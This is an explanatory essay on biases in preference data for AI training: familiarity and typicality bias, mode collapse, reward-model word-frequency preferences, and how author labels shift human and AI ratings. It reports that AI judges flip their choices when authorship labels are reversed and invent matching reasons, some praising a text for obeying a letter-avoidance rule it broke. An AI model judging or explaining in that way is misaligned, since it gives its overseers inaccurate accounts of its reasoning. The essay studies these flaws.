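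The same distinctions apply to text. A rater may enjoy an answer about sleep that she doesn't believe, or believe one that she is certain came from a chatbot. If she is asked only which answer is better, she can use any of these judgements to decide. If she has often read that everyone needs eight hours of sleep, she may pick the answer that repeats this claim because it seems true, and a developer could wrongly conclude that she preferred its style. A separate question about accuracy would help distinguish these two reasons, but familiarity could still make a false claim seem accurate.

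### Raters who see each output once

In nearly all these experiments, participants encountered the same item more than once. A rater comparing two answers has usually never seen either of them, but she may be very familiar with that kind of answer, with its opening summary, headings and closing offer of further help. The research on exposure applies to her only if liking carries over from things she has seen to new things that resemble them.

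There is some evidence that familiarity with a type of thing can make people like new examples of it. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) showed people strings of letters built according to hidden rules, and people later preferred new strings that followed the rules to new strings that broke them. Cutting found a similar effect in recognition. Students claimed to recognise his clearest examples of Degas dancers 9.4% of the time, more than three times the average for all the pictures. He suspected that many were recognising the type of picture, since Degas made some 600 paintings and pastels of dancers. But recognising a type of picture doesn't mean liking it. Letter strings also have no content that could be right or wrong, whereas a rater comparing two medical answers has much more to go on than how familiar they feel.

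Even if liking carries over, it will often make no difference to a comparison. Suppose familiarity adds 0.3 to the Bradley–Terry score of any answer in the usual chatbot style. If both answers are in that style, the gap between their scores is unchanged. If only one is, and the two are otherwise equally good, raters will choose the familiar one about 57% of the time. So the effect would appear when a model writes in an unusual style, and it would discourage developers from allowing such styles. A preference for predictable text in training data would fit this explanation, though it could have other causes.

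Raters would also differ with experience. If Zajonc's logarithmic relation between exposure and liking holds for kinds of text, a newcomer's liking for the usual style should grow quickly over her first few dozen replies. An annotator who has read thousands would keep the liking she had built up, but one more reply would add almost nothing to it. She might instead have tired of bulleted lists, since Montoya and colleagues found that liking can rise and then fall with repeated exposure. The existing experiments don't establish which is more likely, because nobody knows how many chatbot replies are equivalent to 25 brief exposures to a nonsense word.

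A direct test would randomly assign people to read replies laid out either as headed lists or as plain paragraphs for a few weeks, then ask both groups to choose between the two layouts of the same new answers. If familiarity matters, each group should tend to prefer the layout it has been reading. The replies read during those weeks would have to be equally useful in both layouts. Otherwise, people who had read better advice under headings would have learned to expect better advice from that layout, and their preference for it would no longer be an effect of exposure alone.

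## Preference for typical text and its effect on trained models

Developers can also use preference data they already hold to test whether raters like familiar kinds of text, which is quicker but less direct. If raters do, they should tend to choose the more predictable of two equally useful answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and report signs of it in five datasets. They argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, the narrowing of a trained model's outputs to a few common answers.

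Zhang and colleagues illustrate mode collapse with short stories a model wrote when asked to begin with "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. The name Elara appears in many other stories too. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if names were chosen evenly from a list of only 14.

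### Measuring a taste for typical text

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward an answer earns from raters has two main parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under a base model)

The reward also includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so it gives a high probability to wording that writers commonly use in a given context. α is the weight that raters put on this predictability. If α is zero, raters respond only to usefulness. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

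To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the measure of true usefulness and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the difference in this average predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

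More typical answers tended to be rated more helpful, with an α of 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

Most of the other datasets the researchers examined have no separate correctness rating, so they ran a simpler check on four of them. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under five base models. The rate was between 54% and 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This check can't show whether raters prefer typical text or prefer better answers that happen to be more typical. The results also don't reflect only human preferences, because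 GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, and another mixes human and machine labels.

### How training magnifies it

Zhang and colleagues put their two-part reward into the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). The typicality part becomes e^(α × log(probability)/β), which is the same as the probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the starting probability gives

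new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. If several answers are equally useful, the last factor also cancels, leaving only the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability from less typical answers to more typical ones.

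A base model might give three equally useful jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. γ is 2 if α equals β, and 6.7 if α is 0.57 and β is 0.1.

| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 66% | 97% |
| Joke B | 30% | 24% | 3% |
| Joke C | 20% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Chance that two users get the same joke | 38% | 50% | 93% |

Differences in usefulness can outweigh this effect. With α and β both at 0.1, training would raise joke C's probability relative to joke A's if C's true usefulness were more than about 0.09 higher than A's. Typicality therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, stories or a request to name a US state, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a tie-breaker.

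Raters can produce this result even if none of them wanted it. A rater comparing two jokes sees each of them once, and she may sensibly pick the one with the more familiar set-up because she gets it straight away. Her choice doesn't mean she wants to hear it every time she asks, or that everybody else should hear it too. Comparing two answers gives her no way to object to repetition across thousands of conversations.

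The percentages in the table are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. These are equal only for single-token answers. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06 rather than 6.7, and the three jokes would be at 51%, 30% and 19%. Even with β at 0.02, γ would be only about 1.3. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but the HelpSteer estimate does not show that typicality bias is strong enough to cause the observed mode collapse.

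### Other reasons to prefer a predictable answer

Whether α measures familiarity is also uncertain. A base model assigns an answer the same probability whether the rater reads chatbot replies all day or has read only ten, but familiarity depends on the reader. The model was also trained on contracts, computer code and medical papers that most raters have never read. If exposure explains the preference, a measure of what each rater has read should predict that rater's choices better than a base model does.

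Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and relevance, and a preference for the clearer or more relevant answer would not be a bias. "Go to bed at the same time every night" and "Endeavour to preserve nocturnal regularity" give the same correct advice, but the first is both clearer and more predictable. Relevance also affects predictability, because the base model calculates the probability of an answer given the prompt. An answer about sleep that digresses into the history of mattresses may contain no errors, but it will be less predictable than one that keeps to the question.

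Length may matter as well. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable stories were by averaging over their tokens. At first the shortest stories looked very unpredictable, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict and a short text has few later words to offset them. They reduced the problem by giving the scoring model the writing prompt first, and they adjusted for length when analysing preferences between stories. Zhang and colleagues also calculated probabilities given the prompt, but their regression on the matched pairs has no term for length, so if raters favour longer answers, some of that preference could show up in α.

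All of this evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to rewrite one answer in more and less common phrasing and ask raters to choose between the versions. Clarity would be hard to keep constant, since unusual phrasing is often harder to follow. Separate ratings for clarity would help, although raters may call a text clear partly because it is familiar.

### Narrowing before any preference training

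Typicality bias in preference data can only explain the loss of diversity that occurs when a model trains on that data. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate example answers, and Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that much of the loss occurs at this stage. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning on a scale from 0% to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, the method that trains directly on raters' choices.

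About 70% of the total drop therefore came before the model was trained on any preference data. DPO still halved what was left, so these results don't rule out a large role for raters. People who write or select example answers may also favour conventional ones, but the derivation of γ doesn't cover that.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the SFT part of the drop. It argues that the example answers used in SFT cover a much narrower range of subjects and ideas than the base model's training text, and that the model learns this narrowness along with the helpful style. Springer and colleagues had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then used another model to label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones,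 but among released assistant models, the larger ones were less varied. When the researchers ran SFT themselves, training on more examples reduced variety, and the models that fitted the examples most closely were the least varied. This pattern can arise without raters preferring one answer over another.

This seems to conflict with the results of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), which compared models with people by measuring how often, or how closely, two independent answers to the same question match. On three large social surveys, answers from three of the four models initially matched about 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people's did. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people. SFT on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

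The two findings are compatible if SFT teaches a model to match the variety in its examples. Outputs become narrower after training on a narrow set of model answers and can become broader after training on thousands of survey responses. A ratio below 1 doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues either, because they compare a trained model with its own base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with people. A model could lose much of its original variety and still vary more than human programmers do.

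The training stage that reduces diversity most seems to depend on the model. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and others (2026) in which some model families lost most of their diversity during SFT and others during DPO. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that found SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. They also report that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Those stories probably explain such a specific habit better than a general human preference for the familiar does.

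Nik Khah and Bahreini had two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write stories for ten prompts at each stage of training. They used the other family's base model to measure how predictable each family's stories were. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After DPO, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure training on preferences did not make the stories any more predictable. When scored by each family's own fully trained model, however, the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones, which suggests that DPO still changed the writing, but in a way specific to each family.

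Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked each version of the models to judge which of two stories was better. If preference data gives models a general preference for predictable text, judges trained on it should favour the more predictable story more strongly. In the regression, a negative slope means that a judge prefers predictable stories. OLMo-2's slope fell only slightly, from −0.057 for the base model to −0.064 after DPO, while Zephyr's moved the other way, from 0.024 to 0.076. With only ten prompts, the estimates are rough and can't exclude a shift of around five percentage points for the pairs of stories that differed most. A model's judgments may also differ from the preferences that shaped its own writing.

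### Common words in reward models

Reward models can also be checked for typicality bias, because anyone with access to one can use it to score any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 such answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" for one model and "freedom" for another from the same developer.

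Christian and colleagues compared the scores with how often each word occurs in English. They repeated the analysis with a control for each word's emotional tone, because positive words are both more common than negative ones and better answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They did the same for prompts that asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing. The table gives the number of models in which more frequent words had significantly higher scores.

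| Prompt | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues liken this to the mere-exposure effect and conclude that reward models overvalue common words. The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Emotional tone accounts for most of the pattern with "best" but none of it with "worst". The counts show how often the team detected an effect, not how large it was. The model that favoured "LOVE" gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A common word may also be a better answer than a rare one because more people will understand it.

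Even if a reward model does prefer common words, the preference may not come from raters. Christian and colleagues suspect that a reward model's scores partly reflect what it learned about word frequency as a base model. They found a small sign of this inheritance when they compared how similarly reward models ranked the tokens. Closeness on a standard benchmark for reward models was by far the best predictor of similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.69), but sharing a base model made a further small contribution (0.05). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence, tracing differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the probabilities in their base models. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

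This complicates the equation that Zhang and colleagues use, because they estimated α from raters' choices, but a language model is trained on the reward model's scores. If the reward model inherits a bias toward probable text from its own base model, the effective α could be positive even if the raters had no such bias. Cleaning up the preference data would then remove only part of the problem.

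The same experiment showed that a prompt's framing affects reward models' scores. When the prompt used "greatest" or "best", the scores separated degrees of positivity more sharply than degrees of negativity. With "worst", this pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. The scores for "worst" were also not simply the reverse of those for "best", since fragments of computer code scored low on both prompts, while "sonder" and evasive replies such as "depends" scored high on both. Developers normally ask raters which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones. They didn't test this by training a reward model on the opposite question.

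They also compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model ordered two items the same way as the visitors about 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures alongside the names, so their choices are not an ideal standard. Still, the reward models have something in common that these choices don't explain, and shared training data or base models are the obvious possible causes.

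### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for a single joke. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%. Lower thresholds produce more unusual answers.

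"Verbalized Sampling" argues that mode collapse affects each kind of request differently. If a model always gives the most typical response, it answers a request for one joke with the same joke every time. It answers a request for five jokes with a list, which at least contains five. If the request also asks for probabilities, it gives a set of jokes with weights, which can approximate the spread of the original base model. In the paper's test of this explanation, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, these were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas.

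In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with an ordinary request. The version of Tulu 3 that had fallen to 10.8% after DPO reached about 30% with the new prompt, two-thirds of the base model's level. Human raters noticed the difference as well. They scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and Zhang and colleagues included a plain request for several answers without probabilities as a comparison:

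| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had no general advantage for listing many correct answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

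The method takes more time and computation because the model writes five answers instead of one. The basic version also lowered the quality of some creative writing, as scored by an AI judge. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety, but assistant models still produced much less variety than their base models.

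The gains show that a collapsed model can still produce much of the variety it seems to have lost. They are weaker evidence about what caused the collapse, because a prompt that draws out unusual answers should help whether raters, example answers or the reward model's base model made those answers rare.

Verbalized Sampling also has no memory from one request to the next, so a model can offer five different names for a heroine today and the same five tomorrow. To address this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model write each story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program counted earlier names and favoured sets that had appeared less often. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and most of that reduction came from the blanks and multiple proposals, without the counting. Banning the overused names worked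 much less well, because the models overused other names instead.

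## Labels that say who made the output

Raters can prefer familiar or predictable text even when they know nothing about an output beyond its content. Sometimes they also know, or think they know, who made it. Experiments on the label effect measure how that belief affects ratings, usually by comparing ratings given under a human author's name with ratings given under an AI's.

### Pictures labelled as AI art

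De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments in which people looked at art labelled as AI-made. He divided their ratings into perception (basic visual qualities such as colour), meaning (such as profundity and the artist's skill), and emotion and value (such as awe, beauty and liking). AI labels lowered the average rating in all three groups. The effect was small for perception (six studies) and for emotion and value (27 studies), and moderate for meaning (26 studies).

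A "small" effect conventionally means about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the mere-exposure effect for Chinese characters, and a "moderate" one means about 0.5. With an effect of 0.5, someone who believes a person made a picture would, about 64% of the time, rate it higher than someone who believes an AI made it. These figures only illustrate the usual meanings of the terms. Results varied widely between studies. Age, art style and setting explained some of the variation but left much unexplained, so De Rooij concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a structural feature of how people respond to art.

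The experiments date from January 2017 to September 2024 (Dolan, 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness*). Older participants marked AI-labelled art down more than younger ones did. De Rooij suggests that attitudes may be shifting between generations, but a comparison of age groups can't show whether today's young people will judge AI art more harshly as they get older. The label had a smaller effect on meaning and a larger effect on emotion when the art showed recognisable things than when it was abstract. Effects were stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries, which matters for preference data because raters of AI outputs also mostly work online.

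Dolan's headline is a strong interpretation of the perception result. On Walton's account, a picture could actually look different to someone who thinks it is a different kind of thing. But a viewer who has come to dislike a picture may also give it lower scores for everything, including colourfulness. Asking people to match part of the picture to a colour chart would help separate these explanations, because disliking the picture gives them no reason to choose a duller colour.

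De Rooij also told Dolan that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists usually use it as a tool. Some of the effect may therefore be a reaction to the idea of machines replacing artists. A chatbot's answer raises that idea less directly than a painting in a gallery does, so the effect may not be the same size for ordinary text as for pictures.

### Queneau against GPT-4

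The best evidence on text comes from Haverals and Martin's experiment with reversed labels. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a man on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, one in Cockney and one without the letter "e". GPT-4 wrote its own version of each, given Queneau's plainest telling and a short instruction.

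Each of 556 people read five pairs and chose the version in each that better matched the given style. A third saw no authors' names. Another third saw true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and the rest saw the same labels reversed. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI judges. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

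| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know who had written them, and lost that preference when they did. To separate the text effect from the label effect, one can convert the percentages into gaps between Bradley–Terry scores. GPT-4's 47.8% under true labels is a gap of −0.09, and its 61.5% under reversed labels is a gap of 0.47:

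text effect − label effect = −0.09

text effect + label effect = 0.47

The text effect is therefore 0.19 in GPT-4's favour, and the label effect is 0.28 in favour of whichever text is labelled human. If the label affects both texts equally, as assumed, a text effect of 0.19 should give GPT-4 54.7% of the choices when there are no labels, which is very close to the 55.3% it received. A label effect of 0.28 means that people would pick the text labelled human about 57% of the time if the two texts were equally good.

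The 13.7-point gap between true and reversed labels is very unlikely to be chance. The published margins of error match those calculated by treating all 925 choices in each group as independent, although each person made five. Even if each person's five choices counted as one, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. Results for single styles are much less reliable. Only about 32 people judged each style under each labelling, so the margin of error on each style's shift is around 25 points either way.

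People who saw no labels also took longer to decide, about 116 seconds compared with about 90 for the groups that saw them. Those groups may have used the labels to settle close comparisons quickly.

The human label also suggested talent, because it named a published author with a translator. Most participants had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had read it didn't change the result, but participants could guess that a translated writer is good without knowing Queneau. Haverals and Martin tried the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" only on AI judges, whose bias stayed about the same. People might have reacted less to those labels. Because both labels always appeared together, the experiment can't show whether the human name helped one text or the AI name hurt the other.

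GPT-4 is also an old model, released in 2023 and since replaced by several newer generations. Newer models may write better pastiche, which would change the text effect. The label effect depends more on participants' opinions of AI at the time, which may also have changed.

### AI judges and their reasons

Labels affected the AI judges far more than they affected the people. The same calculation gives a label effect of 0.72, so the AI judges would choose the human-labelled version of two equally good texts about 67% of the time. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. To test whether the effect was specific to GPT-4's writing, Haverals and Martin had 14 models write versions and judge them all against Queneau's. On average, the judges chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels.

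Only the AI judges had to explain their choices. In one case, GPT-4o Mini compared Wright's Cockney version with one by Llama 4 Maverick. With the true labels, it chose Wright's and praised the phonetic spelling as lively. When the labels on the same two passages were reversed, it chose Llama's and complained that Wright's was exaggerated and hard to follow.

Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 such pairs of explanations, in which one judge discussed the same two texts under true and reversed labels. The judge's choice changed in 32.5% of them. When a judge discussed obedience to a formal rule in both explanations, the argument switched to favour the other text in 30.1% of cases. Arguments about originality switched in 13.1% of cases and arguments about clarity in 9.0%. Rule-following was among the least stable reasons, which is odd because anyone can check a rule such as a syllable count.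 Haverals and Martin think labels had less influence on what judges said about originality and clarity because Queneau's experiments were so unconventional and sometimes so hard to read.

The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so a new choice would normally come with new reasons. At least one reason changed sides in 96% of the pairs where the choice changed, and almost none did where the choice stayed the same. So the explanations don't show whether the label changed how the model processed the passages or only which one it chose. The coding of the explanations also has limits. Three language models did it, and two researchers who coded a sample by hand often disagreed about whether an explanation mentioned originality.

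The version without the letter "e" is a useful test because it has a right answer. Wright's text obeys the rule, and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's text 28.9% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label (18.2%) than under the true one (38.7%), but with 33 and 31 people in those groups, the difference could easily be chance. The result is consistent with people using the label as evidence but ignoring it when they could check the text themselves. The AI judges could have checked too, but some of them praised GPT-4's text for avoiding the letter.

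Haverals and Martin offer two explanations for the judges' bias but didn't test either one. Preference training may have taught the models to defer to people, or the models may have learned from their training text that writing about AI output is often critical. Comparing a base model with its later versions, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did for predictable stories, would show whether the bias grows with preference training. In the meantime, a developer who uses an AI judge instead of human raters should remove authors' names from the outputs first.

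### An experiment that found no clear effect

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, either with no label or with a line above it that named "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". Participants then rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it. Todasco and Cesare had registered their predictions in advance.

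The researchers expected AI-labelled stories to score lowest and unlabelled ones to fall in the middle. The average over the four ratings was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the order is real, naming any author, human or AI, may raise a story's ratings. De Rooij's meta-analysis included comparisons of AI-labelled art with both unlabelled and human-labelled art, and the two comparisons may not measure the same thing.

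The experiment was too small to rule out a label effect of the size other researchers have found. The human-labelled stories scored 0.20 points higher than the AI-labelled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 points in favour of the AI label to 0.64 in favour of the human one (about −0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations).

With roughly 80 people per label, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations, but only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Testing reliably for the smaller effect would require nearly 400 people per label. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge this and say that any penalty for AI authorship in their setting is probably small.

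Their result is therefore compatible with the Queneau experiment. Choosing one label 57% of the time between equally good texts corresponds to a rating difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, well inside the range above. The Queneau experiment also made the labels harder to ignore, because people saw both at once and had to choose. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* reports a preference for human art among 102 people who were forced to choose, and suggests that ratings, like those from another 250 people, may miss it.

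Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people and excluded 43 who couldn't say afterwards who the author was supposed to be. A few other exclusions left 254. Leaving out people who forgot the label makes sense for testing what a label does once someone has noticed it. But labels that people forget probably influence them less, so the average effect on everyone who sees a label should be smaller than the effect on those who remember it. Forgetting was also more common among people who read one of the stories under the human label (27%) than among everyone else (12%), so the exclusion may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

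### Effort

Labels may affect ratings because people treat effort as a sign of quality, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent writing and refining the story. Typical estimates were 148 minutes with the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes with the AI label. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few people who guessed weeks.) Participants who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 among those who saw the AI label.

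So the label had a very large effect on beliefs about effort and little or no effect on enjoyment. This is hard to explain if beliefs about effort drive enjoyment. In an exploratory analysis of the story "The Endless Summer", Todasco and Cesare estimated that the AI label reduced enjoyment by about 1.0 point by lowering the time estimates and increased it by about 1.1 points in some other way. Perhaps readers were impressed that an AI could write the story. It seems more likely that the calculation gets the causation partly backwards, because people who enjoyed the story guessed that it had taken longer. For the other story, the estimates were a decrease of 0.6 points and an increase of 0.05, which fits the effort explanation better.

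Readers may also have different standards for different authors. Ten minutes is fast for J. Taylor but slow for Claude, so the same estimate could make Taylor seem careless and Claude seem careful. A better test would keep the author the same and vary the stated time, for example by telling some readers that Taylor wrote the story in 20 minutes and others that she took a week.

The role effort plays depends on what the rater has to judge. A buyer who can't assess a translation might reasonably take the hours spent on it as evidence of quality. A reader who has finished a 200-word story has better evidence in the story itself, so it would be an error for effort to affect her rating of its wording. But people also value effort for its own sake, as they do with a hand-knitted scarf. That can legitimately affect how a rater responds to "How much did you enjoy it?" but not to "Which answer explains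 the side effects more clearly?"

### Authenticity

Readers may also care about authenticity, meaning whether the words express what their author thinks or feels. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people rate a text's author before and after learning about AI use. The 261 Japanese participants each read four texts, which ranged from a news report to a letter to a friend in hospital, and rated the supposed author for qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and likability. Participants then saw a notice that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, with those sentences highlighted. They rated the author again and explained any change.

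Ratings generally fell, and they fell further when the stated share of AI was higher. On a seven-point scale, authors' likability ratings fell about half a point more for personal letters than for factual descriptions, and their trustworthiness ratings fell about a third of a point more. Their competence ratings fell about 0.3 points less for letters, so some readers evidently thought that using AI for a letter was competent but not very nice.

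These were ratings of the author, so they don't show that anyone thought less of the writing. The same people also gave ratings before and after hearing that AI wrote 70% of the letter, and seeing the same questions again may have made them feel that the researchers expected a different answer. Showing the letter with the announcement to one group and without it to another would reduce that pressure.

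The participants' explanations suggest several mechanisms. Of 929 comments, 71 mentioned a loss of warmth or sincerity, and 82 said that AI was out of place in that kind of writing. One participant doubted an apology letter because AI had supposedly contributed a tenth of it. Like the widow with the condolence letter, this participant cared about the source itself, because an apology is supposed to come from the person who makes it.

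Another 144 comments were about credibility and expertise. Some of the participants who wrote them wanted to know whether the author had checked what the AI supplied, so they were using the label as evidence. In a further 103 comments, participants complained of laziness or a lack of personal effort, mostly when the stated AI share was at least half.

The 132 comments about mechanical or unnatural style are harder to defend. GPT-4o had drafted every sentence of every text, and one of the researchers had only lightly corrected the Japanese. The participants had also just read the whole text without knowing which sentences the screen would highlight. One participant concluded that the AI had handled the technical side of a text and the human had handled the emotions, although GPT-4o had written both. The announcement may have made participants notice features they had missed, or it may have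 given them a reason for an opinion they had formed on other grounds. The same uncertainty arises when Haverals and Martin's AI judges find new faults in an unchanged passage.

Telling readers that AI wrote none of a text could also raise their opinion of its author. In 58 comments, participants responded to this news, and many said they now admired the author more. Some of the apparent penalty for AI in other experiments may therefore be a bonus for human work, and an experiment needs a neutral condition to tell the two apart. Leaving out the author's name is only roughly neutral, because readers will make their own assumptions about who wrote the text.

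### Attitudes to AI and beliefs about creativity

People's general opinion of AI also affects how they respond to a label. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, each standard deviation increase in positivity towards AI raised the likelihood of recommending an AI-labelled story by 1.17 points, and a human-labelled one by only 0.39. Judging from these slopes and the group averages, a reader one standard deviation below the mean in positivity would score an AI-labelled story roughly 1.1 points lower than a human-labelled one. For a reader one standard deviation above the mean, the gap would disappear or slightly reverse. A company that recruits AI enthusiasts could therefore get different results from one that recruits sceptics, even with the same outputs. Knowing more about AI seems to have a similar effect, as Nakano and colleagues found smaller drops among participants who scored higher on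 AI literacy.

Dislike of AI is irrelevant to whether a sentence is clear or a claim is true, but it may be relevant to whether someone recommends an output. Someone who thinks AI companies have exploited writers may make a considered choice not to promote an AI story she enjoyed. Developers who ask raters only which output is "better" leave them to decide whether such objections count.

Some people believe that only humans can be creative. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments, with 1,708 participants in all, in which people liked the same work less when it was labelled as AI-made. The paper attributes this to people seeing the AI-labelled work as less creative and so feeling less awe. In the third experiment, which used two AI-made paintings, the bias came entirely from participants who scored high on the belief that only humans can be creative, according to PsyPost's *Artworks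 are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are labeled as AI-made* (2023).

Whether these participants made a mistake depends on what they meant by "creative". If they meant how someone came to make the painting, the maker is relevant, and a participant who thinks machines can't be creative is being consistent when she gives the AI-labelled painting a low score, though she could be wrong about machines. If they meant how surprising or inventive the picture looks, they should give the same picture the same score under either label. Lower ratings for awe can be defended in a similar way, because people are often impressed by what a person managed to do, not just by the result.

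### Names of models and companies

Much preference data compares two AI outputs, so the contrast between human and AI labels seldom applies directly. Knowing that a chatbot wrote both answers doesn't change a rater's choice if it affects her opinion of each equally, but the effects can differ. Nakano and colleagues found that likability fell more for personal letters than for factual descriptions. None of these experiments tested it, but a rater who knows that a chatbot wrote both answers to a message about a bereavement might find the heartfelt one hollow and choose the plainer one, even if she would have preferred the heartfelt one from a friend.

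The labels in two of the experiments named a model, GPT-4 in one and Claude in the other, but the alternative was always a human author or no author. An effect could come from the model's name or from the author being identified as an AI, so evidence on human and AI labels doesn't establish how model or company names affect comparisons between AI outputs.

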